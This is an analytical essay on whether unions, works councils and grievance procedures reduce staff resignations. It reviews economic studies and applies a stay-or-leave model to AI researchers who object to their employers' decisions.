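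Representatives could also coordinate resignations. Ten people who leave together over one named decision give the public clearer information than ten who leave months apart for different reasons. If they announce their intention first, the company can still change the decision and keep them. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* describes a conditional pledge that would begin with a survey asking researchers under what circumstances they would act on their concerns, and what stops them. A staff council could run that survey without telling managers who answered.

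A joint walkout would still remove many likely objectors at once, as in the last row of the table. The group could reduce this loss by agreeing that staff who make models more capable will leave while those who test them stay. The testers would keep seeing the results, and those who left could say publicly what they knew without breaching confidentiality.

Most people leave without making a public statement, but staff representatives could ask every leaver the same few questions and publish the totals each year. Outsiders would then know how many had left over a safety objection, even if none of them wanted to be named. A staff body that did all this might not reduce turnover, and could even raise it, because staff would find it safer to resign and explain why.

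## Whether unions, councils and grievance procedures reduce quits

Since the 1970s, economists have consistently found that union members resign less often than workers without a union, but they disagree about why. Unions usually raise pay, which gives workers more to lose by leaving, whether or not anyone listens to them. The reason matters at AI developers because the organisers at Google DeepMind did not set out to raise pay. If higher pay explains the whole difference, a union that did not raise pay would prevent few resignations.

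### Two ways a union could lower quits

Richard Freeman and James Medoff argued in *What Do Unions Do?* (1984) that unions reduce quits through both pay and voice. A union can raise wages and benefits above what its members would earn elsewhere. Economists call this the monopoly effect, because the employer has to buy labour from a single seller. Freeman and Medoff thought the voice effect came mainly from grievance procedures that end in arbitration and from rules that reward long service.

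Employees need an organisation to speak for them because many working conditions affect everyone at once. Suppose a company's slow publication review costs each of its 200 researchers the equivalent of $1,000 a year, and persuading management to speed it up would cost one researcher $5,000 in time and goodwill. She would spend $5,000 to gain $1,000, so she has no reason to do it alone, even though the delay costs the staff $200,000 a year in total. Economists would call a faster review a public good, because people who did nothing to obtain it benefit as much as those who did. Individuals acting separately tend to provide too little of such goods. If all 200 researchers shared the $5,000 cost through a representative, each would pay $25.

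If staff have no representative, a company may learn about a problem only when people resign. Freeman (1978), in *A Fixed Effect Logit Model of the Impact of Unionism on Quits*, notes that many people would have to leave before an employer could tell what its staff wanted. The first to leave are also those with the best outside options, and they may not want the same things as everyone else.

A grievance procedure should also lower quits because, in Freeman's account, an unhappy worker will generally file a grievance before she considers resigning. She stays if she wins, and if she loses and still leaves, the delay itself lowers the quit rate. In his example, people stay at a firm for ten years on average, so 10 per cent quit each year. If everyone left six months later, the rate would fall to about 9.5 per cent.

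That example assumes that every leaver tries the procedure first. If only one in ten did, the quit rate would fall from 10 to 9.95 per cent, too small a change for an employer to notice. A procedure therefore has to resolve a fair number of complaints to make much difference to quits.

Freeman adds that workers will not file grievances unless they have some chance of winning. Unions could usually offer that chance. In 1975, 99 per cent of major American union contracts contained a grievance procedure and 95 per cent provided for arbitration. In a 1968 survey, at most 30 per cent of large non-union firms had a formal procedure and only 11 per cent allowed outside arbitration.

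### The same people with and without a union

Freeman tested the theory on a University of Michigan survey that interviewed the same Americans every year. His data covered 4,058 people from 1968 to 1972, or 20,290 yearly decisions to quit or stay. People quit in 8.3 per cent of cases. Among workers on the same hourly wage, union members were 2.9 percentage points less likely to quit, a reduction of about 35 per cent from the average rate. He estimated that an employer would have had to raise wages by 142 per cent to get the same reduction.

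The obvious objection is that union members may be people who seldom quit anyway. Organising a workplace can take years, so it appeals most to workers who expect to be there when the effort pays off. To deal with this, Freeman compared each person with himself or herself in different years. In simplified form, his equation for one person in one year was:

quit = −a × union + h + e

Here "quit" and "union" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no, *a* is the effect of the union, *h* is the person's own tendency to quit, and *e* covers everything else. Nobody can measure *h*, but if it stays the same over time, subtracting one year from another removes it:

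change in quit = −a × change in union + change in e

The estimate was again 2.9 points, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 1.3 to 4.5 points. If people who were already less likely to quit had simply chosen union jobs, the effect should have shrunk or disappeared.

An equation of this kind can predict impossible probabilities, such as a negative chance of quitting, so Freeman repeated the comparison with a model designed for yes-or-no outcomes. This model uses only data on people who quit in some years and stayed in others. Among the 877 who quit exactly once, belonging to a union lowered the odds of quitting by about 31 per cent, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 51 per cent.

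The estimated effect of pay on quits held up less well under the same test. When Freeman compared people with themselves, the estimated effect of an extra dollar an hour fell by about two-thirds, which suggests that much of it came from other differences between higher and lower earners.

However, Freeman's method controls only for personal traits that stay the same. Someone who has children and buys a house may look for a secure union job and then remain in it, and the method would count the effect of those changes as an effect of the union. People also usually move between union and non-union work by changing employers, so their pension, commute and manager change too, and the method does not control for those differences. Freeman shows fairly convincingly that something about union jobs keeps people in them, but his data cannot identify what it is.

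### Why controlling for wages does not isolate voice

Freeman returned to the question in a better-known article, *The Exit-Voice Tradeoff in the Labor Market* (1980). He found that wages and union membership both strongly predicted quits, and that the union effect remained after he controlled for wages. He attributed the remaining effect to voice. This inference is weak because he did not measure voice directly, and the remaining effect would also include the effects of anything else that unions change.

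Two workers may earn the same hourly wage while one has a better pension, more holiday and cheaper health insurance. If the union negotiated those benefits, any effect they have on quits is an effect of pay, but a study that controls only for wages will attribute it to workers having a voice.

Studies that compare union and non-union workers on equal wages can miss a difference in what those workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose two technicians both earn $40 an hour. The one without a union could earn $40 at another firm. The other earns $40 because her union won a high rate, and she could earn only $34 elsewhere. She would lose $6 an hour by leaving, so she is less likely to quit than the non-union technician, even if her union never takes up a complaint.

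Controlling for pay can also hide some of the voice effect. If staff tell management through a representative that night shifts are badly paid, and management raises the rate, any resulting fall in quits is due to voice, but a study that holds pay constant leaves it out.

The most direct attempt to measure both channels, pay and voice, is a study of American trucking companies. For *Unionization, Compensation, and Voice Effects on Quits and Retention* (2000), Delery, Gupta and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the personnel managers of 1,072 companies and received 379 replies. They asked about drivers' pay, benefits and time at home, and about four things that could count as voice: formal grievance procedures, participation in decisions, layoffs by seniority and pay by seniority.

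At firms where at least half the drivers had union representation, 74 per cent of drivers had been with the firm for more than two years, compared with 56 per cent at other firms. Much of that gap reflected the kinds of firm that had unions, since older companies were more likely to have one and also lost fewer drivers. With size, age and type of haulage held constant, full union coverage was associated with a gap of about 9 points. With pay, benefits and time at home also held constant, the gap was less than one point.

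The results for quits, which cover 157 firms, are less clear. Without controls for pay and benefits, a fully unionised firm had roughly half the quit rate of a similar non-union firm. With those controls, its rate was about a quarter lower, but chance could plausibly explain that difference in so small a sample. Formal grievance procedures had almost no relationship with quits after controlling for the other variables, and the four voice measures together added no statistically significant explanatory power.

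Delery and colleagues conclude that unions keep drivers mainly through pay and benefits, but their estimates suggest that higher pay accounted for only a fairly small part of the effect. Union firms paid about 8 per cent more than non-union firms, which would lower quits by about 13 per cent on those estimates. Their drivers also got home about 20 times a month, compared with 12 or 13 at non-union firms, which would lower quits by about 21 per cent. Part of the difference in time at home arises because unions were more common at firms with shorter routes, but Delery and colleagues also say that time at home is negotiable and that unions probably influence it.

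Getting home more often is a working condition, and a rota that allows it is close to a public good because one driver can rarely change it alone. Delery and colleagues counted time at home as compensation. If drivers won better rotas by complaining through their union, the study treated one of the main results of collective voice as an effect of compensation. The study is therefore better evidence that grievance procedures alone did little to reduce quits than that collective voice did little.

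Trucking is also an unusual industry in which to study quits. Estimates of annual driver turnover at the time ran from 38 to 200 per cent, drivers worked alone, and many identified more with the occupation than with any employer. The questionnaire recorded how many drivers a grievance procedure covered, but not how often they used it or won. All the answers describe a single period, so they cannot show whether quits fell after a firm unionized.

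Studies from other countries give the voice explanation more support. Delery and colleagues cite a British study by Wilson and Peel and an Australian one by Miller and Mulvey, both from 1991. In each, union members quit less after allowing for wages, and wages had no clear relationship with quits. These results make it less likely that wages alone explain the difference, though they don't show that voice was the cause.

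*Union Membership*, a study of employees' intention to leave, found that non-union employees were more likely to plan to leave if they were dissatisfied with any of five aspects of their job, while among union members this was true of only one aspect. The result fits the voice theory, since people who expect their union to fix a problem have less reason to leave over it. But the same result would appear if dissatisfied union members were staying for the money. Intention to leave is also a poor measure of quits, because many people who say they plan to leave never do.

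### Works councils in Germany

Works councils should be a better test than unions of whether giving employees a voice reduces quits, because councils do not call strikes for higher wages. In *Works Councils and Separations*, Hirsch, Schank and Schnabel (2010) used a large set of German records linking employees to their employers, and found that people at workplaces with a council were less likely to move to another job. The difference was largest among employees who had joined recently.

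Hirsch and colleagues tried to separate voice from the monopoly effect and from what they call insurance, meaning protection against losing one's job. They found monopoly effects in every version of their analysis, but clear voice effects only among recent recruits and insurance effects only among people employed for more than two years. They conclude that councils to some extent serve a particular clientele.

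A plausible explanation for the finding on recent recruits is that new employees usually have the least influence of their own, so they gain more from having a representative. A manager may listen to someone with ten years' service even without a council. The study does not establish this explanation.

Its main weakness is that German employees have a right to a works council but have to set one up themselves. People who expect to stay have more reason to make the effort, which would make councils look better at retaining staff than they are. Councils could also look worse than they are if employees form them when layoffs threaten or relations with management have broken down. German councils also have some veto powers, so even a perfect comparison would measure the combined effect of voice and power.

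### Finland's 150-employee threshold

A Finnish law that took effect in 1991 allows a cleaner test, because it gave staff a right to representation in company decisions only at firms with at least 150 employees. A firm with 160 people is much like one with 140, apart from what the law requires. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared firms that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with firms that had 50 to 149, before and after the law. The two groups' departure rates had moved in parallel before 1991, so if they diverged afterwards, the law would be the most likely cause.

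The Finnish law changed little besides representation, whereas size thresholds in other countries often trigger several rules at once. In France, for example, firms large enough to need a works council also face stricter rules on dismissal, so economists cannot easily separate the effects of each rule.

It also gave staff a voice with very little power. Companies and employees could agree on almost any arrangement. If they failed to agree, staff could elect representatives to a fifth of the seats on a board or management group, and the company chose which one. Most firms that adopted representation by 1992 put employees on the management team, and fewer than 2 per cent of those employees could vote there. When Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 worker representatives in 2020, almost none thought they could influence strategic decisions, and one said that in their group "everything comes already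 decided".

The table gives the estimated effects on departures in the years after the law.

| Type of departure | Effect on yearly rate | Relative change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to another employer (mostly quits) | −0.7 points | −7% | −2.7 to +1.3 points |
| Out of work (mostly layoffs) | −2.2 points | −13% | −3.6 to −0.8 points |
| All departures | −2.9 points | −12% | −5.5 to −0.4 points |

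Attrition fell with representation, but the fall in quits was too small to distinguish from chance. Representation therefore seems to have protected people from losing their jobs without making them less likely to take another one. Harju and colleagues, who published the study in an economics journal in 2025, reached the same conclusion and say it contradicts the exit-voice theory.

The pattern is almost the reverse of the one Freeman described, in which American unions lowered quits but had little effect on other permanent departures. Finnish representatives gave avoiding layoffs as one of their main goals, and they began work during a severe recession. American unions often won rules that based layoffs on seniority, which affect who loses their job more than how many people do. A staff body seems to reduce the kind of departure that it has both a reason and the means to prevent.

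The Finnish result is weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears, because comparing the two groups of firms understates the size of any effect of the right to representation. Some firms in the larger group shrank below 150 employees and some in the smaller group grew past that size. Averaged over the period, the share of firms whose staff had the right was therefore only about 39 percentage points higher in the larger group. Harju and colleagues divide by that difference to estimate the effect of having the right, which makes every estimate about two and a half times as large.

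This changes the estimated fall in moves to another employer from 0.7 percentage points to about 1.8, with a range of roughly −7 to +3 points. Before the law, about 9.7 per cent of staff moved straight to another employer each year. If Freeman's reduction of 35 per cent had applied in Finland, that rate would have fallen by 3.4 points, which is well inside the range. The dilution is probably greater still, since the law led only about half of the eligible firms to set up representation. The study therefore finds no sign of a large effect on quits, but it cannot rule one out.

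The researchers had no data on why people left, so they treated a move to a new job within about 30 days as voluntary and every other departure as involuntary. A person who resigned in protest and took three months to find other work would therefore count as an involuntary departure. Such people were surely rare in Finland in the 1990s, but they are the people the campaign for representation at AI developers hopes to keep.

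Finnish workers had other reasons not to respond. Unemployment rose from 3.5 per cent to about 16.5 per cent, and people seldom resign when there are few other jobs. Union agreements already covered about 95 per cent of employees, and most firms had shop-floor representatives with rights to information and consultation, so the new right added only a little. To check whether shop-floor representation had already had the effect expected of the new right, Harju and colleagues studied a 2008 law that extended such representation to firms with as few as 20 employees. That law also had limited effects.

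A council can apparently improve what management knows without changing how many people resign. Output per worker rose by about 7 per cent with representation, which the paper attributes to better communication between staff and management. Surveyed employees also reported somewhat better jobs.

### Why causal estimates may be smaller than correlations

Some of the gap between the Finnish result and the older union studies probably comes from differences between firms. Unions tend to survive at long-established employers, where people would stay longer anyway. In the trucking data, the correlation between union coverage and quits was −0.43 before allowing for size, age and type of haulage, and −0.29 after. Good management, a profitable niche or a pleasant town could also lower quits, and no questionnaire will capture every such difference.

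The policies also differ. An American union contract brought higher pay, seniority rules, arbitration and a representative on the shop floor, while the Finnish law only gave workers a seat in meetings. Even with perfect data on both, the union contract should have had the larger effect, so the difference between the two estimates is not a measure of the error in the earlier research.

Correlations can also understate the effect on quits. Workers often organise because they are unhappy. If a union forms at a company where unusually many people are quitting, and it reduces quits only to the normal level, a comparison with other companies will show no benefit.

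Field experiments avoid most of these problems, because the researcher decides which workers get a new channel. Harju and colleagues cite several in Indian garment factories and Chinese manufacturing, where quits fell and job satisfaction rose. The experiments used tools such as anonymous surveys and participatory meetings rather than elected representatives. They provide some of the best causal evidence that voice can reduce quits, and that evidence supports channels an employer can run without a union.

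Their results may depend on how much voice workers already had. A first anonymous survey can reveal that a supervisor is abusive or that the canteen makes people ill, and management can act within weeks. A tenth survey at a company that already holds open meetings would probably reveal much less. Harju and colleagues suggest that such differences may explain why the Asian experiments reduced quits and the Finnish law apparently did not.

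### Grievance procedures with and without a union

Most studies compare workplaces that have a union with workplaces that don't, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the grievance procedure. *Grievance Procedure Strength and Teacher Quits* (Rees, 1991) instead compared public school teachers in New York State in the mid-1970s whose union contracts contained grievance procedures of different strengths. Teachers with either of the two strongest types of procedure were less likely to quit than those with weaker ones.

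All the teachers had union contracts, so the presence of a union cannot explain the difference in quits. Rees attributes it to voice. But a union strong enough to win a good grievance procedure may also have won smaller classes or a more reasonable head teacher, and either could keep teachers in the job. It would help to know whether quits fell more in districts that strengthened their procedures than in districts that did not.

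*Employee Voice, Human Resource Practices, and Quit Rates* (Batt, Colvin and Keefe, 2002) is the most relevant study for a company choosing between a union and its own channels. It used a 1998 survey of workplaces in the American telecommunications industry to compare three kinds of employee voice, controlling for pay and many other personnel practices.

| Kind of voice | Link with quits |
|---|---|
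| Union representation | Fewer quits |
| Problem-solving groups and self-directed teams | Fewer quits |
| Dispute procedures without a union | No significant link |

The union result contradicts the trucking study, where the link became insignificant after adjusting for pay and benefits. Telecommunications staff work together in offices, call centres and field crews, so they may have more use for collective representation than drivers who spend the day alone. Both studies found that a formal grievance procedure by itself was not associated with fewer quits.

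Non-union procedures might fail to keep people because employees expect the manager who hears the appeal to side with the manager who made the decision, fear that filing will hurt their careers, or do not know the procedure exists. Freeman's condition applies here, since people who see no chance of winning will resign without filing. If so, an employer could improve its procedure without recognising a union, by adding an outside arbitrator and publishing how often complainants win.

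The result could also be misleading. Companies may introduce a dispute procedure because too many people are leaving. If the procedure then brings quits down to the industry average, a survey from a single year will show no difference between companies with and without one. Batt and colleagues had only the 1998 survey, so they could not compare the same workplace before and after it introduced a procedure. Their finding neither supports nor disproves the claim that company-run procedures retain staff.

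The result for teams matters as much as the result for unions. A problem-solving group meets away from ordinary work to deal with a shared problem, and a self-directed team makes many of its own decisions. Neither requires anyone to accuse a manager of wrongdoing. People may stay because they can change things as part of their job. Researchers at AI developers ask for something similar when they say they want influence over what gets built.

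The study also clearly linked other workplace practices to quits. Quit rates were lower in workplaces with higher relative wages and more internal promotion, and higher in those with electronic monitoring, variable pay or more temporary staff. A union could bargain over all of these, so its benefits may come partly from changing them. Because Batt and colleagues control for these practices, they probably understate a union's overall effect, but they give a better estimate of what representation adds when everything else is equal.

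### People who complain and people who keep quiet

Hirschman expected loyal people to speak up before they left. Boroff and Lewin (1997), in *Loyalty, Voice, and Intent to Exit a Union Firm*, tested this on non-management staff at a large multinational telecommunications company in 1991. They measured voice by how often employees filed grievances, and exit by whether employees intended to leave. Their most useful analysis covers only employees who said the company had treated them unfairly at some time, and who therefore had something to complain about.

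Loyal employees in this group were less likely to plan to leave, as Hirschman would have expected. They were also less likely to file a grievance, which contradicts him. Boroff and Lewin conclude that loyal employees who had suffered unfair treatment mostly kept quiet, even though they had a union and a formal grievance procedure.

The study covers one company and relies on employees' own reports of their loyalty and treatment. Filing a grievance and losing could make someone less loyal, so low loyalty may be a result of filing rather than a cause. Some loyal employees may have complained informally to a manager, which the count of grievances would miss. The study also missed anyone angry enough to have resigned before 1991.

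Even so, the result is a reason not to read too much into a low quit rate. Attrition could be the same whether staff stay because their complaints succeed or stay and keep their complaints to themselves. To tell which, management would need to ask employees in confidence whether they had held back a complaint.

Studies that follow the people who complain can also mislead, because a higher departure rate among them does not show that the procedure drives people out. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees file a grievance in a year, and 15 of them (30 per cent) leave within the next twelve months, compared with 10 per cent of the other 950.

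One explanation for the higher turnover among people who file grievances is selection, since something had already gone wrong for them and they were more likely to leave anyway. Another is that managers retaliate with poor reviews and dull assignments. A company can't tell from the number of departures alone whether its procedure reduced or increased them. Suppose 15 of 50 complainants leave. If 20 would have left without a procedure, it kept five people in their jobs. If only 10 would have left without one, and retaliation drove out the rest, the procedure led to five more departures.

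| | Selection | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Filers who left | 15 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Would have left without a procedure | 20 | 10 |
| Effect of the procedure on filers | 5 fewer departures | 5 more departures |
| What to expect of filers who won | They stay more often than those who lost | They leave often too, especially if the manager they beat still supervises them |
| What to expect of performance ratings | Low or falling before the grievance | Falling only afterwards |

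The last two rows give tests that might distinguish the explanations, though neither is conclusive. A filer's ratings could fall afterwards because the dispute distracted her from her work. She could also win and then leave because the hearing taught her something about her employer. Comparing filers with colleagues who suffered the same treatment but stayed silent would be more informative. Boroff and Lewin came closer to this by focusing on unfairly treated employees, but they measured intentions instead of following people over time.

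Both explanations can be true at the same company, and which matters more may depend on who runs the procedure. An outside arbitrator can reverse a dismissal but would find it hard to establish that a manager stopped inviting someone to meetings because she had complained. Fear of such retaliation would also explain some of the silence among loyal staff.

Comparing filers with everyone else also misses any benefit to employees who never file. A manager who knows that an employee can appeal may treat the whole team more fairly. If so, a procedure could lower quits among the 950 while the 50 who use it still leave at a high rate. Rees's comparison can detect this effect because it covers all teachers under each type of contract. An employer that wants to know whether its procedure reduces quits should track them across the whole workforce, and treat departures among filers as a separate check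 for retaliation.

### The evidence ranked by mechanism

The table ranks the mechanisms by how strong the evidence is that they reduce quits. A mechanism near the bottom may still work, because some of the lower rows rest on a single study or on estimates too imprecise to be conclusive.

| Rank and mechanism | Evidence | Finding on quits | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay, benefits and schedules that a union negotiates | Delery and colleagues; Hirsch and colleagues; Batt and colleagues on wages | Fewer quits; in trucking these account for most of the union effect | Better employers may offer better terms anyway; British and Australian studies found no clear wage effect |
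| 2. Surveys and meetings that give workers a new channel | Experiments in India and China cited by Harju and colleagues | Fewer quits | Factory workers who may have had little voice before |
| 3. Union representation beyond its effect on wages | Freeman; Batt and colleagues; weaker in Delery and colleagues | About a third fewer quits in Freeman's data | Benefits and differences between jobs may explain part of it |
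| 4. Problem-solving groups and self-directed teams | Batt and colleagues | Fewer quits | One industry in one year |
| 5. Strong grievance procedures in union contracts | Rees; no separate effect in Delery and colleagues | Fewer quits among teachers, none detected among drivers | Strong unions may win other improvements too |
| 6. Works councils, through voice alone | Hirsch and colleagues | Clear effect only among recent recruits | Staff choose whether to set up a council |
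| 7. Consultation without decision-making power | Harju and colleagues | No clear effect on quits; fewer layoffs | Wide range of uncertainty, and a deep recession |
| 8. Dispute procedures without a union | Batt and colleagues | No significant link | Firms may adopt them because people are leaving |

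## Whether the findings carry over to AI researchers

Most of the evidence on unions and quits comes from truck drivers, teachers, telephone staff and factory workers. Few of these workers could have doubled their pay by moving to a competitor, and their complaints were mostly about their own treatment. AI researchers may have several employers bidding for them and millions of dollars in shares that they would lose by leaving, and their objections may be about harm to strangers.

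### A model of staying and leaving

Suppose a researcher compares the coming year at her present employer with the same year somewhere else. She stays if

w + e − k(1 − p) ≥ o

Here *w* is her pay, *e* is the value of the shares she would lose by leaving, and *o* is her best outside offer, including what the work itself is worth to her. Her discomfort at working with an unmet objection is *k*, measured as the money that would just make up for it, and *p* is the chance that raising the objection gets it met.

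Suppose her pay is $2 million, her shares are worth $1 million and the outside offer is $2.8 million. These amounts are realistic for the richest developers. OpenAI's British staff received an average of about $3.1 million in 2025, according to Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026), and that average includes sales and marketing staff, who presumably earn much less than researchers. If she has no objection, staying is worth $3 million to her, $200,000 more than leaving.

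A mild objection might put *k* at $0.5 million. If she has a one in ten chance of getting it met, her expected discomfort is equivalent to losing $450,000, so staying is worth only $2.55 million and she quits. If a better channel raises the chance to seven in ten, staying is worth $2.85 million and she stays. But if *k* is $5 million, because she thinks the company's next model could kill people, staying is worth only $1.5 million even with a seven in ten chance. She would need a 96 per cent chance to stay.

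The table shows the lowest *p* that would keep her, with pay and shares as before.

| Discomfort (*k*) | Outside offer of $1.8m | Outside offer of $2.8m | Outside offer of $3.2m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1m | Stays at any *p* | Stays at any *p* | Leaves at any *p* |
| $0.5m | Stays at any *p* | 0.60 | Leaves at any *p* |
| $1m | Stays at any *p* | 0.80 | Leaves at any *p* |
| $5m | 0.76 | 0.96 | Leaves at any *p* |

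If a channel gives staff a hearing and nothing more, mild objectors will stay but strong ones will still leave. Being heard might reduce the discomfort, *k*, somewhat, since people mind a decision less when they have had a hearing. If *k* fell by a third while *p* stayed at 0.1, someone whose *k* was originally $0.3 million would now stay, but someone whose *k* was originally $5 million would still bear a cost of $3 million.

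This could make a weak channel look successful. Suppose ten objectors have the pay, shares and offer above, eight with mild objections (*k* of $0.5 million) and two with strong ones ($5 million). Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.7 cuts resignations from ten to two, but the two who still resign are the only ones who thought the danger was grave.

The model treats *p* and *o* as separate, but a good outside offer can make managers listen. Suppose the mild objector's best offer is $2.6 million and her managers more or less ignore her, so *p* is 0.1 and she quits. If the offer rises to $2.8 million and her managers, worried about losing her, raise *p* to 0.7, she stays. Scott Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that people thinking of quitting could first threaten to quit unless they get what they want.

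The model also leaves out any satisfaction staff get from objecting from inside the company. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) describes Joshua Carroll, a product manager at Google who objected to Israel's use of the company's technology in Gaza. He kept his job and joined the Tech Workers Coalition, which helps technology staff organise, and he called organising "one of the most impactful things that we can be doing". Someone who feels this way has a reason to stay even when *p* is low, at least until the organising seems pointless.

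Nobody has measured *k* for AI researchers, and many people would refuse to put a price on such an objection. Resignations give a rough lower limit on it. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares vested. If he decided as the model assumes, his discomfort must have outweighed everything he would have gained by staying.

### How AI researchers differ from the workers studied

| Difference | What changes in the model | Effect of better channels on quits |
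|---|---|---|
| Large outside offers | *o* rises | Weaker, unless managers listen because they fear losing people |
| Unequal pay within a team | The margin for staying varies from person to person | Weaker for the best paid |
| Unvested shares | *e* rises | Weaker for mild objectors, who would stay anyway; stronger for strong ones |
| Few competing employers | The same objection may apply at the new job | Stronger for people with large offers |
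| Objections about harm to others | *k* can be very large | Weaker if the channel only listens; stronger if it can change decisions |
| Work that AI may take over | *o* and *p* both fall later | Weaker over time |

AI researchers differ most in their outside offers. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes a dinner at which colleagues of a Chinese researcher who had changed employer guessed that his pay had gone up by half. It had tripled, from 1 million to 3 million yuan, and everyone at the table revised their idea of what they could earn. One departure can raise *o* for a whole team, because people act on the offer they think they could get.

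For the most sought-after AI researchers, no grievance procedure could outweigh the pay that rival companies offer. The Korean journalist 이 reports in *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타* that Meta offered Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's foundation models team, more than $200 million over several years. He accepted, and several of his colleagues followed him.

Higher pay does not always persuade researchers to move, though. ByteDance's model team tries to offer 50 per cent more than OpenAI or Anthropic when competing for a researcher, according to World Journal's *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才*, yet many candidates stay with American companies for the chance to work on the most advanced models and for better work-life balance. A researcher who turns down $1.5 million to keep a job paying $1 million values other things about that job at $500,000 a year or more, though some of that may be the prospect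 of her shares rising. Staff representatives could usefully point out that a developer loses an advantage it did not have to pay for if it gives such people dull product work or stops them publishing.

Unequal pay complicates any collective approach. Wallstreetcn reports that at China's large technology companies, ordinary researchers earn 2 to 3 million yuan a year, ten or twenty people at each company earn more than 10 million, and a handful earn about 100 million. The union members Freeman studied mostly worked under standard pay rates. Paying everyone a standard rate high enough to interest the top earners would be prohibitively expensive, so a union could do little to raise the pay of the staff whom rivals most want.

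The people with the most bargaining power are too few to win a ballot on their own. A recruiter said that 1,000 to 2,000 people in the world can develop and deploy a foundation model. Even if all of them worked at the ten companies that Zeki Data tracks, they would make up less than a tenth of the 20,900 technical staff at those companies. A union at DeepMind would need votes from hundreds of people outside this group, and support from people inside it for a strike threat to worry management.

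Unvested shares give staff a reason to stay whether or not anyone listens to them. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) says that Anthropic reported "regrettable attrition" of 1 per cent in the year to September 2026, citing the company's filing for its stock market listing. The term usually covers only departures that a company would have liked to prevent, so the figure should be lower than overall attrition. Anthropic credits its culture, but the year ended two months before the listing, so employees who left during it might have given up a lot of money. Attrition after staff can sell their shares will be a better test of the culture.

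The shares also change which objectors a better channel can keep. Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.7 turns a quit into a stay only if the margin for staying, w + e − o, is between 0.3 and 0.9 times *k*. That range is $150,000 to $450,000 for a mild objector and $1.5 million to $4.5 million for a strong one. A researcher with a large unvested grant can easily have a margin in the strong objector's range. A channel that would fail to keep a strong objector on ordinary pay might therefore keep her while her shares are vesting.

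Pay and shares do not guarantee a stable workforce. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, cites figures from the tracker People in AI showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. At Anthropic the typical researcher had been there only 0.8 years, mainly because the company had grown so fast. Most workers in the older union studies had far longer to build up the seniority that union contracts reward.

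Only a few companies can employ someone who wants to build the largest models. A recruiter in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) counts about a dozen in China that can sustain heavy spending on pre-training. Of nearly 70 specialists who left ByteDance's model team in a year, roughly 30 went to one competitor, Tencent. The shortage of employers matters most to people who object to something the whole industry does. Lovely lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the companies that accepted the same Pentagon terms as Google, so a DeepMind researcher who objects to those terms would have the same objection at OpenAI.

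An outside offer is worth less to an objector if she would have the same objection at the new job. In the table above, no channel could match a $3.2 million offer to the mild objector. If the new employer has the same contract and would also give her a one in ten chance of changing it, that offer is worth $2.75 million to her. She still leaves if her present employer ignores her, because staying is then worth $2.55 million. A channel with a seven in ten chance of success raises the value of staying to $2.85 million, which is enough to keep her.

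The usual remedies work less well for objections about harm to others. A better rota satisfies a truck driver who complained about his old one. A pay rise can keep a strong objector at the company, but it does nothing about the harm she objects to. With *k* at $5 million and *p* at 0.1, the company would have to raise her pay from $2 million to $6.3 million. Rich developers can afford that for a few people, and Google's pay rises at DeepMind in 2017 worked in much the same way.

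Whether a researcher leaves may also depend on whether she fears the harm itself or her own part in it. Sofia Liguori told Steinhorn that she could no longer find motivation in her daily work at DeepMind, and leaving freed her from that work. But resigning doesn't relieve a researcher who mainly fears that AI will escape control, because she will be in just as much danger afterwards. If she thinks she can reduce the danger from inside the company, she has good reason to stay even when she is very worried.

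### Highly paid professions that bargain collectively

Technology workers seldom join unions. Steinhorn cites official American figures showing that 3.7 per cent of workers in computing and mathematical jobs are union members, against 10 per cent in other jobs. High pay partly explains this, but several highly paid professions have strong unions, and these offer a rough test of the model.

| Profession in the United States | What the union agreement sets | Room for individual pay | What affects leaving |
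|---|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters and actors | Minimum fees, repeat payments, limits on the use of AI | Agents negotiate higher fees | People work by the project and keep their union pension and health plans when they change studios |
| Major league baseball players | Minimum salary, arbitration, when a player may change teams | Stars negotiate their own contracts | The union won more freedom to move |
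| Airline pilots | Pay by aircraft and years of service | Very little | Pilots lose their seniority when they move |
| Boeing engineers | Minimum pay and a fund for rises | Managers share out much of the fund by performance | No special barrier |
| Hospital residents (doctors in training) | Pay by year of training, leave, working conditions | Very little | Leaving partway can end a specialist career |

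Screenwriting is the clearest example of a union coexisting with star pay. The Writers Guild of America negotiates minimum pay for scripts, and writers in demand negotiate more through their agents. In baseball, the minimum salary for 2026 is $780,000, while Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets is worth $765 million over 15 years, or about 65 times as much a year. A similar arrangement could suit an AI developer, whose staff could collectively negotiate minimum terms on severance, freedom to criticise and protection from retaliation, and leave salaries to individual negotiation.

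The Boeing engineers are probably the nearest match in temperament and training. Their union, the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace, bargains over a fund for pay rises, which managers then divide among individuals. In 2000 its members went on strike for 40 days and disrupted aircraft deliveries, although many had never seen themselves as people who would strike. That is encouraging for the DeepMind organisers, but the dispute was largely about pay and benefits, so it is weak evidence of whether engineers would strike over harm to strangers.

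The best evidence on turnover comes from pilots. A captain who moves to another large airline usually starts at the bottom of its seniority list, with lower pay and worse schedules. In the model this is a very large *e*, and experienced pilots at the large American airlines rarely move to a rival. Most pilots at the smaller regional airlines also have unions and seniority lists, but large numbers left when the large airlines were hiring heavily in 2021 and 2022. As the model predicts, union contracts kept pilots from leaving when the outside offer was poor, but not when it was much better.

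AI researchers are unlikely to accept a seniority system. Rival developers sometimes pay the most for people who recently worked on a new technique, and those people would leave if their pay depended on length of service. A union at an AI developer would therefore lack the tool that seems to work best for retaining pilots.

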